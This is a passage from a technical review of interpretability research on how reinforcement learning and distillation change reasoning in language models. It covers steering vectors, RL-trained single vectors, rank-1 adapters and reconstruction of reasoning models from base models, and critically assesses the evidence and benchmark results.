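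The two studies probably found different stages of the process. Troitskii and colleagues measured effects at the last token before "wait", which favours features that help to produce the word. Ward and colleagues' direction comes from an earlier layer, about ten tokens earlier, and does not directly promote the word. One could test the connection by steering with this direction and checking which of the 100 features become more active.

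### Evidence from models trained with reinforcement learning

Nobody seems to have repeated Ward and colleagues' full comparison on a model trained by reinforcement learning alone. In *ReflCtrl*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) repeated part of it on QwQ-32B, which was trained with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. They split solutions into steps, identified reflective steps by keywords, and computed the difference in mean activations between reflective and other steps at the first token of each step. They then steered only at those tokens, which damages the text less than steering at every token. Negative strengths suppress reflection. Each entry below gives accuracy, with the number of reasoning tokens in brackets. GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems.

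| Model and benchmark | Strength −0.96 | Unsteered | Strength +0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Llama 8B, GSM8K | 88.3% (821) | 90.1% (1,596) | 90.3% (3,577) |
| Distilled Llama 8B, MATH-500 | 82.1% (2,738) | 86.0% (4,001) | 86.9% (6,018) |
| QwQ-32B, GSM8K | 96.4% (1,007) | 96.5% (1,489) | 96.4% (2,257) |
| QwQ-32B, MATH-500 | 92.7% (2,993) | 93.1% (3,786) | 93.1% (5,029) |

Steering with a direction of this kind also works in a model trained with reinforcement learning. The reflection that steering removed contributed little to QwQ-32B's performance, although this may be due to the model's size. The vector came from QwQ-32B itself, so the experiment does not show whether its base model had the same direction.

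Activity along the direction helps predict whether the answer is correct, which Yan and colleagues take as evidence that uncertainty triggers reflection. This evidence is weakest for QwQ-32B, where the predictor scored only 0.56, compared with 0.77 and 0.85 for the two distilled models (0.5 is chance).

*The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a direct test. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B on CountDown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The trained model tries combinations one at a time and marks each with either "this works" or "not" followed by the wrong result. This check determines whether it stops or tries again.

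The researchers found that 33 of the model's 576 attention heads attended to the target number when the model reached a correct solution. Switching off all 33, or just three of them, almost always stopped the model from recognising a correct solution, so it went on searching. The researchers also switched off random sets of heads as a control, but this is a weak comparison because most heads do not attend to the target at all. They found the three heads by switching off more heads until the intervention worked perfectly, and other scoring methods gave different small sets. Switching off these three heads is therefore one way to break the check, but they are probably not the whole mechanism.

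Lee and colleagues then gave the original Qwen2.5-3B five worked examples of the game and repeated the test. Switching off the 33 heads disrupted its checking almost as reliably, but switching off the three heads had less effect. They suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened an existing mechanism and concentrated it in fewer heads. The first claim is well supported, but the second is harder to judge because they chose the three heads in the trained model and the base model needed a different prompt. Checking a sum against a number in the prompt is also much simpler than noticing that a proof has gone wrong.

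In a distilled 14-billion-parameter model, the same kind of intervention mostly caused a temporary error. The model rejected a correct solution, then wrote "Wait" and accepted it. Backtracking can therefore hide the effect of an ablation from a researcher who looks only at the final answer.

Reinforcement learning also appears to improve backtracking beyond what imitation provides. In *BODHI*, Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate 30,000 maze solutions and then applied RLVR on 12,000 mazes. RLVR made the models better at backtracking, but the study did not look for features behind the improvement. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* by Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), the features that GRPO strengthened most in a small Qwen model mainly concerned formatting and the boundaries between steps.

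## Single vectors trained by reinforcement learning

Most of the experiments so far search a trained model for a feature and then try to show that the model uses it. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) avoid this search by freezing the model's weights, adding one vector to its activations, and training only that vector with reinforcement learning. Nothing else differs between the trained and untrained models, so any change in behaviour must come from the vector. Researchers can then work out how the vector raises the score, although ordinary training, which changes all the weights, may raise it differently.

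### One vector at one layer

The vector s starts at zero, and the model adds it to the residual stream after one chosen layer, at every token. This is ordinary steering, except that training sets the vector's direction and length. Training follows the usual RLVR loop on DeepScaleR, a public set of mathematics problems, with 16 rollouts for each of 128 problems per update. A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the average for that problem, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model specialised in mathematics, the vector has 3,584 entries, compared with the model's 7.6 billion weights. The other model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, was already tuned to follow instructions.

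The team trained one vector per training run, each at a different layer, and compared the results with training vectors at all layers together and with training all the weights. The table gives average accuracy in percent on six mathematics benchmarks: AIME 2024 and 2025, AMC23, MATH-500, Minerva and OlympiadBench. In the sampled runs, the model draws each token at random from its probabilities (a temperature of 1). In the greedy runs, it always takes the most probable token.

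| What was trained | Qwen, sampled | Qwen, greedy | Llama, sampled | Llama, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.3 | 24.8 | 11.7 | 21.5 |
| Last-layer vector | 29.4 | 38.7 | 14.7 | 21.6 |
| Penultimate-layer vector | 36.9 | 39.6 | 20.1 | 23.1 |
| Best single-layer vector | 40.1 | 43.9 | 24.7 | 26.6 |
| Vectors at all layers | 42.9 | 42.6 | 25.8 | – |
| All weights | 43.8 | 46.0 | 26.4 | 28.4 |

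(The paper's greedy figures for Llama with vectors at all layers are identical to the sampled ones, which looks like a copying error, so that cell is empty.)

With sampling, the best single vector closes almost 90% of the gap between the untrained and fully trained models, in both Qwen and Llama. Choosing the best of about 30 layers inflates this figure slightly, but most layers of Qwen score between 35 and 40, except layers 23 and 24, which score about 21. Sinii and colleagues traced this drop to the normalisation step at the start of layer 25, since adding the vector just after that step largely restored its effect. A steering experiment can evidently fail because of where researchers add the vector. The scores average three rounds of evaluation but not repeated training runs, so it is unclear how much a layer's vector would vary between runs.

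### The last layer and the word "To"

After the last layer, and leaving aside a final normalisation, the model only multiplies the activation by the matrix that gives the token scores, W_U, so

$$W_U(h + s) = W_U h + W_U s$$

The last-layer vector therefore adds a fixed bonus or penalty to each token's score, the same at every position. It can affect the reasoning only by changing which tokens the model writes. In Qwen, this vector alone closes 51% of the gap to full training.

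The token most closely aligned with Qwen's last-layer vector is "To", with a cosine similarity of 0.37, which is high for a space of 3,584 dimensions. The team measured how the vector changed token probabilities on 1,000 prompts and found the largest increases for "To" as the first token of the solution. The vector boosts "To" equally at every position, but in the middle of a sentence "To" is usually so improbable that the boost makes no difference.

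They then appended "To" to each prompt and ran the untrained model without any vector. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points with both sampling and greedy decoding. This increase was about 75% of the gain from the last-layer vector. It was just over a third of the gain from training all the weights when both models sampled, and about half under greedy decoding. A response that begins with "To" probably continues with something like "To solve this problem, we need to", which leads into a worked solution. The team reports no comparison with other opening words, so any typical opening of a worked solution might work just as well.

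The effect is weaker in Llama, where the last-layer vector closes only 20% of the gap and its alignment with any token is at most 0.12. The vector mainly promotes "Step" as the first token. Appending "Step" to the prompt also helped. Under greedy decoding it helped more than the vector did, perhaps because the vector keeps disturbing later tokens. Training on a different dataset, open-s1, led to the same two words.

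### Following the penultimate vector through the last block

A vector added one layer earlier does better, and only one block processes it before the output. In that block, the attention heads act first and the MLP second:

$$Y = X + \mathrm{Attention}(X), \qquad Z = Y + \mathrm{MLP}(Y)$$

Both steps normalise their input first. Sinii and colleagues used a form of path patching. They added the trained vector at X, where both steps process it; at Y, where it skips attention; or at Z, where it skips the whole block.

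In Qwen, adding the vector at Z worked about as well as the last-layer vector, so part of its effect goes straight to the output. Adding it at Y kept over half of the full gain. Training a new vector at Y gives clearer evidence of the MLP's contribution. This vector reached 38.8%, while the last-layer vector, which is in effect trained at Z, reached 29.4%. Only the MLP lies between Y and Z, so passing through it adds about 9 points.

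To find what attention contributed, the team kept the original vector at Y and also fed it to one part of one attention head at a time. A head's queries and keys determine which tokens it reads from, and its values determine what it copies. Feeding the vector to the values of one particular head recovered the full result, while feeding it to any single head's queries or keys made little difference.

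This does not mean that the head moves information around differently. A head outputs a weighted average of the values, with weights a_j that sum to 1. If every token's value gains the same vector, then

$$\sum_j a_j\,(v_j + sW_V) = \sum_j a_j v_j + sW_V$$

whatever the weights are. The head simply adds a transformed copy of the vector to the residual stream, which one could do just as well after attention. The derivation leaves out the normalisation before attention, and patching one head at a time could miss a change that needs several heads. But the success of the vector trained at Y confirms that attention is not needed to reach this accuracy.

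The Llama results are less clear. Skipping attention kept about 70% of the penultimate vector's gain, and no single query, key, value or whole head recovered the rest, so several heads probably contribute together. Yet a vector trained after attention scored 19.9%, nearly the same as the original vector's 20.1%. The original vector may well use attention even though another vector can do about as well without it.

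In the team's examples from Qwen, the vector raises the probability of "To" at the start, of "calculations" where the model would have written "solution", and of newlines and Python comment markers. The team suggests that "calculations" keeps the model from finishing too early, and that the comment markers support reasoning inside code. They did not test these ideas by inserting the tokens, although they had done so with "To".

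### Whether different layers do the same job

Because vectors at many layers produce similar scores, an early vector might turn into a later layer's vector on its way through the network. To check this, Sinii and colleagues measured how far a vector added at layer i shifts the activation at a later layer ℓ:

$$\Delta_{\ell,i}(x) = h^{(\ell)}(x;\,s_i) - h^{(\ell)}(x)$$

The shift soon stops resembling the vectors trained at the layers it reaches. In Qwen, the shift caused by layer 14's vector has a cosine similarity of 0.53 with layer 15's vector and 0.23 with layer 17's, and from layer 19 onwards the similarity stays between 0.05 and 0.15.

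Dissimilar vectors can still have the same effect. The team cites earlier work that found more than 800 mutually perpendicular vectors that all made a model write code. They therefore trained additional vectors at layers 14 and 15, each perpendicular to the ones before it, and accuracy fell with every new vector. They conclude that steering at different layers relies on different learned mechanisms.

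This conclusion goes further than the evidence. The perpendicular vectors show that some directions within a layer work better than others, but not how layers compare. The shifts also become similar again by the end of the network, so although the vectors may work in different ways, all except the last-layer one change the output in much the same way. At the final layer, the average shifts caused by any two of the vectors from layers 0 to 26 have a cosine similarity of at least 0.75, while the last-layer vector's shift has a similarity of only about 0.21 with the others.

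### Moving vectors between models

If reinforcement learning strengthens directions that related models share, vectors trained on one model should also help a related one. Sinii and colleagues tested this by moving vectors at all layers between models of the same size and family. Each entry below is average accuracy in percent. The number in brackets is the gain from the transferred vectors as a share of the gain the receiving model gets from its own vectors.

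| Receiving model | No vectors | Own vectors | Base model's vectors | Instruct model's vectors | Math model's vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (base) | 0.5 | 22.7 | – | 9.0 (0.38) | 7.6 (0.32) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 13.4 | 23.8 | 23.2 (0.94) | – | 16.6 (0.31) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 11.3 | 34.1 | 19.5 (0.36) | 16.1 (0.21) | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 12.0 | 36.4 | – | 20.8 (0.36) | 30.0 (0.74) |
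| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 35.8 | 38.9 | 37.5 (0.55) | – | 34.8 (−0.34) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 14.3 | 42.8 | 23.4 (0.32) | 15.8 (0.05) | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 0.9 | 9.2 | – | 3.2 (0.28) | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3.3 | 21.8 | 17.0 (0.74) | – | – |

Most transfers help, but the normalised gains can be misleading. The only negative value, −0.34, is a drop of one point. It looks large because it is normalised by the gain Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gets from its own vectors, which is only 3 points.

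The Llama result depends on the prompt. In the table, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct uses a prompt template modelled on DeepSeek-R1's, which suits it badly, and the base model's vectors raise its score from 3.3% to 17.0%. With the template from the main experiments, it scores 11.8% without the vectors and 11.7% with them. A direction that improved mathematical reasoning in general should have helped with both templates, so these vectors seem mostly to help the model handle an unfamiliar prompt.

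### Format and randomness

The table of layers shows that switching the untrained model from sampling to greedy decoding also raises the scores, by 10.5 points in Qwen and 9.8 in Llama. When the models before and after training both use greedy decoding, the gain from training all the weights falls from 29.5 to 21.2 points in Qwen, and from 14.7 to 6.9 in Llama. A good part of the gain measured with sampling therefore comes from making the model's choices less random.

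For example, suppose a solution contains 20 points at which the model gives the right token a probability of 90% and a wrong one 10%. The model gets all 20 right only 12% of the time. If training doubles every token's score before the scores are converted into probabilities, the right token's probability rises to 98.8% and the success rate to 78%, although the ranking of the tokens has not changed. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) notes that such rescaling does not affect greedy decoding, because the highest-scoring token stays the same. Yue and colleagues also found that a trained model is less random than its base model at the same temperature. To match the randomness of Qwen2.5-7B at a temperature of 0.6 on AMC23, they had to raise the trained model's temperature to 0.9.

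The format of prompts and answers accounts for more of the gain, though it is hard to say how much. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5 base models improve by about 60% without a chat template around the question, and that a mismatched template can destroy abilities that reinforcement learning then rebuilds. Different groups' results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 are consistent with this. Sinii and colleagues' untrained model scores 37.7% with sampling and 52.2% with greedy decoding, while Chen and colleagues, in the study of overtraining described earlier, started from 64.5%. After full training, the two groups' models reached about 80% and 77.5%, respectively. These final scores are close, so most of the difference in the reported gains comes from how well each group's set-up suited the untrained model.

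*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, reports an even lower starting accuracy. Training vectors at all layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 0.6% to 73.8%, compared with 78.9% for full training. The reward required the answer to appear in a box, and a score of 0.6% on grade-school problems more likely reflects missing boxes than an inability to do arithmetic.

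Under greedy decoding, the best single vector in Qwen adds 19 points, and appending "To" accounts for only 10 or 11 of them. The rest could come from better reasoning, other changes in format, or both. Counting how often the untrained model fails to finish or box its answer would help distinguish these explanations, as would comparing the vectors with a well-chosen prompt.

### What a sufficient vector can show

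A constant vector doesn't change the pretrained weights, so the steered model can only use computations that those weights already support. The 2025 paper takes this as evidence that reinforcement learning amplifies existing skills, assuming that a vector can only amplify features the model already has. That assumption is plausible but not certain, because later layers are nonlinear and a vector could make existing features combine in ways they never do in the base model. Liu and Chen's results on planted pathways, described earlier, make this a real concern for trained vectors.

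The fact that a vector is sufficient also does not mean that full training finds the same solution. Many different vectors raise the score, and an algorithm that may change only 3,584 numbers has to find something those numbers can do. A more direct test would run the base and fully trained models on the same text, see whether their activations differ along the learned vector, and remove that direction from the fully trained model. Sinii and colleagues compare their vectors with full training only by accuracy. (The next section turns to separate vectors for different categories of reasoning.)

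### Rank-1 adapters

A rank-1 adapter is slightly more flexible than a constant vector. It changes a weight matrix W by the product of two trained vectors, a and b, so that for an input x

$$W'x = Wx + b\,(a \cdot x)$$

The adapter always pushes in direction b, but how strongly it pushes depends on the input. For example, it could learn to act only when a calculation looks wrong, which a constant vector cannot do. The general method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), uses r such pairs of vectors for each matrix.

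Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) report in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* that rank-1 adapters recover 73–90% of the improvement from training all the weights of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. But both versions were trained by supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, so the result concerns distillation rather than reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Rank-1 adapters | All weights | Share recovered |
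|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH-500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The adapters cover seven matrices in every layer, which gives 448 adapter strengths at each token. Some are easy to interpret, including one that fires on "Wait". Removing all the attention adapters lowered performance but left the model better than before training, while removing all the MLP adapters made it worse than before training on one of the three benchmarks. The MLP adapters evidently matter more, although the two groups were trained together and each may depend on the other. Steering along individual adapter directions was inconclusive. Noticeable effects required more than 50 times the normal strength, and the model then tended to write "Wait", which could be a general reaction to disturbance.

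*LoRA Without Regret*, from Thinking Machines, reports that rank-1 adapters trained with reinforcement learning matched full training on mathematics problems with Llama-3.1-8B. The company attributes this to how little information a right-or-wrong reward carries. About 10,000 problems with 32 rollouts each provide at most 320,000 bits, while the adapters have 3 million parameters. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 numbers, which recombine directions already prominent in the weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 76% to 91% with GRPO but only to 83% with SFT. However, another table in the paper gives the untrained model 88.2%, which would reduce the GRPO gain to under 4 points. The method was also less effective on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Averaged over six benchmarks, training 196 numbers achieved 29% of the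 gain from full training on that model, compared with 87% on the Instruct model.

In *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning to a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model that could already write long solutions in the required format. Rank-1 adapters left its average score at 40.5%, where it started, while full training raised it to 44.9%. Perhaps tiny updates work well when a model mainly needs to produce what it already can, and less well once it has made those easy gains. The learning rate may also explain the result. Yin and colleagues used the same rate for both methods in their main comparison, whereas Thinking Machines tuned it separately for each rank and found that LoRA needs about ten times the rate that suits full training.

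Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, simplified the weight changes that full training had already made. They subtracted the base model's weights from the trained model's, kept only the strongest rank-1 part of the change in each matrix, rescaled it to the size of the whole change, and added it to the base model. The resulting model had on average 99% of the fully trained model's accuracy. This is a ratio of accuracies, so the share of the gain recovered is lower whenever the base model scores above zero. The same procedure worked much less well for supervised fine-tuning and distillation.

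This is better evidence about full training than a separately trained vector or adapter can give, because the rank-1 parts come from the full update. It also suggests that the change is simple, though less simple than a constant vector, since the effect of each rank-1 part depends on the input. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) finds that the directions the update writes to are simple, but that its dependence on the input is complex and hard to capture at low rank. A constant vector is the same for every input, so it cannot reproduce that part of what full training learns.

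## Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base model

Venhoff and colleagues trained a separate vector for each of several activities, such as calculating or breaking a problem into parts, instead of one constant vector. They then used a reasoning model to select, at each token, which vector to add to its base model's activations. They call the method constructive model diffing, because it rebuilds the difference between two models from interpretable parts. If the steered base model solves nearly as many problems as the reasoning model, the base model could presumably carry out the steps already, and training mainly taught it when to take them. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches this timing, whereas distillation installs new mechanisms.

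### From sentences to category vectors

The categories come from an SAE with only 5 to 15 features, of which at most three may be active per sentence. The team trained it on the reasoning model's activations, averaged over each sentence the model wrote. With so few features, the SAE works much like a clustering method. In the paper's first version, from October 2025, the data were 430,122 sentences written in response to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark that covers many academic subjects. A language model read the strongest examples for each feature and gave the feature a title, such as "Numeric Calculation Steps" or "Problem Decomposition". A few categories, such as "Recalling Legal Doctrines", are of little use in mathematics.

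An SAE feature that detects an activity need not cause it, so the team trained new vectors in the base model. They collected the reasoning model's solutions to 9,794 questions, about half of them from the training set of the MATH benchmark, and had the base model read them. Wherever the base model's top prediction differed from the token that the reasoning model had written, they ran the reasoning model's activation through the SAE and took the strongest feature as the category c. They then steered the base model's activation h at that position:

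$$h' = h + \alpha_c(h)\,v_c$$

Here v_c is the vector for the category, and a small network computes the nonnegative strength α_c from the base model's activation. Training adjusts the vectors and the small network to make the reasoning model's token more probable. The base model's weights stay frozen, but for Qwen2.5-32B, whose activations have 5,120 entries, the shared part of the small network alone adds about 2.6 million weights.

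The steered model, which the paper calls a hybrid, generates text in the same way. The base model continues unaided unless the reasoning model predicts a different next token. In that case, the reasoning model's SAE selects a category and the base model continues from the steered activation.

In one example, Qwen2.5-32B is asked for the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| when |ax² + bx + c| ≤ 1 for every x from 0 to 1. It fails without steering. When about 12% of the tokens are steered with vectors chosen by Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, it first arrives at 1, writes that this "seems to be an underestimation", and then tries a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1. These values satisfy the condition at x = 0, 1/2 and 1, and give the correct answer, 17.

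### Results for nine pairs of models

The main measure is recovery, the share of the accuracy gap between the base model and the reasoning model that the hybrid closes. Recovery averaged about 76% for four Open-Reasoner-Zero models, trained only with reinforcement learning, and about 20% for QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for distilled models, but the four distilled pairs average 8.5%, and the average is about 11% only if QwQ-32B is included.

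The table shows how much steering each hybrid received on MATH-500 and which category it used most.

| Reasoning model | Training | Categories | Tokens steered | Most used category (share of steered tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-0.5B | RL | 10 | 5.9% | Algebraic Manipulation Steps (36%) |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B | RL | 10 | 4.9% | Substitution and Computation (19%) |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | RL | 10 | 5.9% | Stepwise Analysis (29%) |
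| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | RL | 15 | 12.2% | Performing Calculations (37%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Distilled | 15 | 12.0% | Metacognitive Self-Prompts (23%) |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Distilled | 15 | 12.5% | Restating the Question (23%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Distilled | 5 | 12.9% | Problem Restatement (82%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distilled | 15 | 23.4% | Evaluating Expressions (41%) |
| QwQ-32B | SFT, then RL | 10 | 22.7% | Arithmetic Computation Steps (27%) |

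Across all benchmarks, the hybrids in the first group needed steering at 5% to 12% of tokens, and the distilled hybrids at 12% to 29%. The distilled hybrids recovered less of the gap despite receiving more steering.

Recovery averaged 76% but varied widely between benchmarks. For Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, the hybrid did best on GSM8K, recovering 93.6% on grade-school problems, where a base model needs the least help. Recovery was 59.8% on MATH-500 and 49.2% on another 1,000 MATH problems that appear in neither the training data nor MATH-500. About half of the advantage from reinforcement learning therefore remained unexplained on those 1,000 problems, the largest set of competition problems.

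Recovery is also unstable when the gap between the base and reasoning models is small, as it was for the transferred vectors in the previous section. In the October 2025 version, recovery for the distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen model was 81.8% on GSM8K, because the hybrid solved nine more of the 500 problems than the base model and the reasoning model solved 11 more. In the same version, the unsteered Qwen2.5-32B scored 59.4% on MATH-500 in one comparison and 63.4% in another, so a gap of two points could easily be noise.

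The category vectors vary from one training run to the next. For each pair, the team trained three sets and kept the one with the highest recovery on 788 separate questions. This avoids selecting on the benchmarks, but the published figures still come from the best of three runs, so a typical run would probably do somewhat worse.

Part of the gap may come from prompting. The base models and the hybrids were prompted only to answer the question, while the reasoning models were also told to reason step by step and box the final answer. The team chose the plain prompt so that any reasoning in the hybrid would come from the vectors. But with that prompt, a vector can raise accuracy by doing what a sentence in the prompt could have done. In the hybrid for the smallest Open-Reasoner-Zero model, 28% of the steered tokens on MATH-500 were in the category "Answer Declarations", which includes opening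 an answer tag and boxing the result. A well-prompted base model would be a useful comparison, especially since appending just the word "To" to the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 10 points in Sinii and colleagues' experiments.

### Four controls and a test of the dictionary

The team tested the method with four ablations: picking the category at random, replacing the trained vectors with random ones, keeping only the magnitude of the intervention, and steering at random positions. With random categories, recovery was only 20% to 28%. Random vectors made the hybrid worse than the base model, with recoveries of −28% and −13%. The trained directions clearly matter, as does matching them to the category the SAE detects. But there was still some recovery with random categories, so part of the effect comes from steering that is useful in several categories.

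These controls are much more convincing than those in the October 2025 version. The earlier hybrid added a general "bias" vector, trained on random stretches of the reasoning model's text, along with the category vectors. With QwQ-32B as the reasoning model, this raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on MATH-500 from 63.4% to 84.4%. But the bias vector alone raised it to 76.8%, nearly two thirds of the gain. Adding random vectors to the bias vector gave 77.2%, and adding the trained vectors for randomly chosen categories gave 77.8%. Choosing the right category at the right time therefore added less than 7 points. The bias vector mostly captured style and structure, such as fuller explanations. The later version omits it, so the gain has to come from the category vectors.

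The SAE's categories would mean little if they changed with the random seed. As mentioned earlier, small SAEs are more stable across seeds than large ones. However, the stability test used 15 features at layer 16, whereas the team chose the vectors for Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B using an SAE with 10 features at layer 20. The result probably carries over, but the team did not test that SAE.

The hybrid also uses the SAE to classify the activation at a single token during generation, although the SAE was trained on activations averaged over whole sentences. For the distilled 14-billion-parameter model, the SAE assigned 82% of the steered tokens on MATH-500 to "Problem Restatement" and 17% to "Metacognitive Markers", which covers phrases like "Let me think". Under 1% went to "Numeric Computation", although these were mathematics problems. It is more plausible that the SAE classifies single tokens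 badly than that 82% of the steered tokens were restating the problem.

### How much the reasoning model contributes

The base model generates the hybrid's text, but the reasoning model supplies the tokens used to train the vectors and, during generation, determines where to steer and with which vector. A high recovery could therefore reflect the reasoning model's contribution as much as the base model's abilities.

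If steering worked perfectly and both models always took their most probable token, the hybrid would copy the reasoning model word for word. The base model would write the same token anyway wherever the two models agreed, and the vector would make it write the reasoning model's token wherever they disagreed. Recovery would then be 100% regardless of what the base model understood. Recovery therefore measures how well 15 or fewer vectors can correct the base model's choices where the models disagree.

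Venhoff and colleagues anticipated a version of this objection in October 2025, arguing that 15 vectors contain too little information to determine the right tokens across hundreds of different problems, so the vectors must activate ways of reasoning that the base model already has. This is a good argument against the idea that the vectors store solutions, but it doesn't account for the information in the reasoning model's choices of where to steer and which vector to use. In a 1,000-token solution with 12% of tokens steered, specifying the steered positions takes up to about 530 bits, and specifying one of 15 categories at each takes up to about 470 more. A whole-number answer between 0 and 999 takes only 10 bits. Much of the information in the choices is presumably predictable from the text, and the base model could not decode most of the rest, but the small number of vectors doesn't rule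 out substantial help from these choices.

How much could such help achieve without any vectors? *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, bears directly on this. The team compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning: SimpleRL, which used GRPO, and DAPO, which used a variant that allows larger upward changes in a token's probability. At each token, they measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the models' next-token probabilities p and q:

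$$D = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac12(p+q)$$

KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. D is 0 if the models agree exactly and is at most 0.69. If one model gives two tokens probabilities of 90% and 10% while the other gives each 50%, D is about 0.1. On AIME 2024, D was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO.

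The team then let the base model write solutions and sampled the next token from the trained model wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold. The table excludes substitutions where both models would have written the same token.

| Trained model | Benchmark | Tokens replaced per solution | Base accuracy | Accuracy with replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | AIME 2024 | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
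| SimpleRL | AIME 2025 | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3% | over 14% |
| DAPO | AIME 2024 | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | AIME 2025 | 230 (6.5%) | 5% | over 33% |

These scores are about as high as the trained models' scores. Replacements in the other direction were just as effective. Putting 29 of the base model's tokens into each SimpleRL solution lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 25.5% to the base model's level. These results partly follow from the design, since a mixture that uses the trained model wherever the two models differ noticeably is almost the trained model. It is more surprising that they differ noticeably in so few places. Accuracy also rose gradually with the number of replacements, and even the first few helped.

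Inserting the trained model's tokens at 1.5% to 8% of positions reproduces its reasoning, as constructive model diffing does with vectors at 5% to 12% of positions, and does so more completely on harder problems. The category vectors may work largely by making the base model more likely to choose those tokens. This would require only a small change, because where the two models diverged strongly, the trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL.

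Both experiments support the view that the base model can do most of the reasoning between the points of disagreement. A result from the previous section casts doubt on the stronger claim about timing. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one constant vector trained by reinforcement learning closed almost 90% of the gap to full training without a reasoning model's help. A constant vector doesn't specify when to calculate or check. Its effect can still vary with context, because later layers respond differently to different inputs, but it evidently works without another model controlling its timing.

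Even if reinforcement learning teaches timing, deciding when to act could require new computation. To check a sum at the right moment, a model has to detect that something may be wrong, and the hybrid relies on the reasoning model for this. Venhoff and colleagues say that reinforcement learning teaches heuristics of this kind, so their result is compatible with new mechanisms in the part that selects what to do next. One could test this by training a selector that takes only the base model's activations as input. If it chose positions and categories nearly as well as the reasoning model, the base model would already contain most of the information needed for the timing.

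Evidence from a single network avoids the problem of outside help. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) examines models that can answer with or without an explicit thinking stage. Reinforcement learning only in the non-thinking mode raised accuracy in that mode, but much of the gain came from behaviour the models had already shown in thinking mode. Interventions on weights, activations and attention heads all supported this. This is clear evidence that training can change access to an existing ability, but that ability may not have come from pretraining, because the models already had a thinking mode.

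### Why distilled models resist reconstruction

The low recovery for distilled models is Venhoff and colleagues' best answer to the objection that the hybrid's gains come from the reasoning model. Hybrids built with distilled models received the same kind of help, at more tokens, and still recovered little, so outside information alone is not enough. The differences that reinforcement learning makes must be easier to reproduce with a few vectors than those that distillation makes.

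The paper's second piece of evidence supports the same conclusion. During training, the category vectors reached a much lower loss for models trained purely by reinforcement learning, so the steered base models predicted those models' tokens better. Venhoff and colleagues call the two findings independent, but the hybrids use the same vectors whose loss is compared, and vectors that fail to predict the reasoning model's tokens are unlikely to make a good hybrid.

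Neither finding shows that distillation taught new mechanisms. Although a successful reconstruction is evidence that a base model can perform the steps, a reconstruction may fail only because the method found poor vectors. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledged in October 2025 that low recovery for their two smallest base models, both paired with distilled models, might indicate "less clean steering directions". This could also explain low recovery in other cases.

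The paper's history gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. In the earlier version, recovery on MATH-500 was 60.4% and 57.1% for distilled models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, and 91% for QwQ-32B. At the time, the team suggested that distillation, too, might mainly teach a model when to use its existing skills. The later version changed the prompt, the training of the vectors and how the hybrid sets their strength. Average recovery for distilled models fell to 8.5%, and the team reversed its conclusion about them. The new design has better controls, and much of the recovery under the old one came from its bias vector. But the models had not changed, so a figure that depends this much on the procedure is weak evidence about what they learned.

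Nasvytis (2025), in *Reproducibility Report*, tried to reproduce the earlier method on its smallest distilled pair, which had shown no gain on GSM8K. The original accuracies were 83.8% for the base model and 80.8% for the hybrid. With the answer checker from the released code, the reproduction gave 66.4% and 51.8%. A more tolerant checker raised these to 78.4% and 59.4%, so accuracy depended heavily on how the models formatted their answers. The released code uses a language model as its default grader, which Nasvytis could not afford, so part of the discrepancy may come from grading. The attempt provides little evidence about the later method, though it suggests that the first one was fragile.

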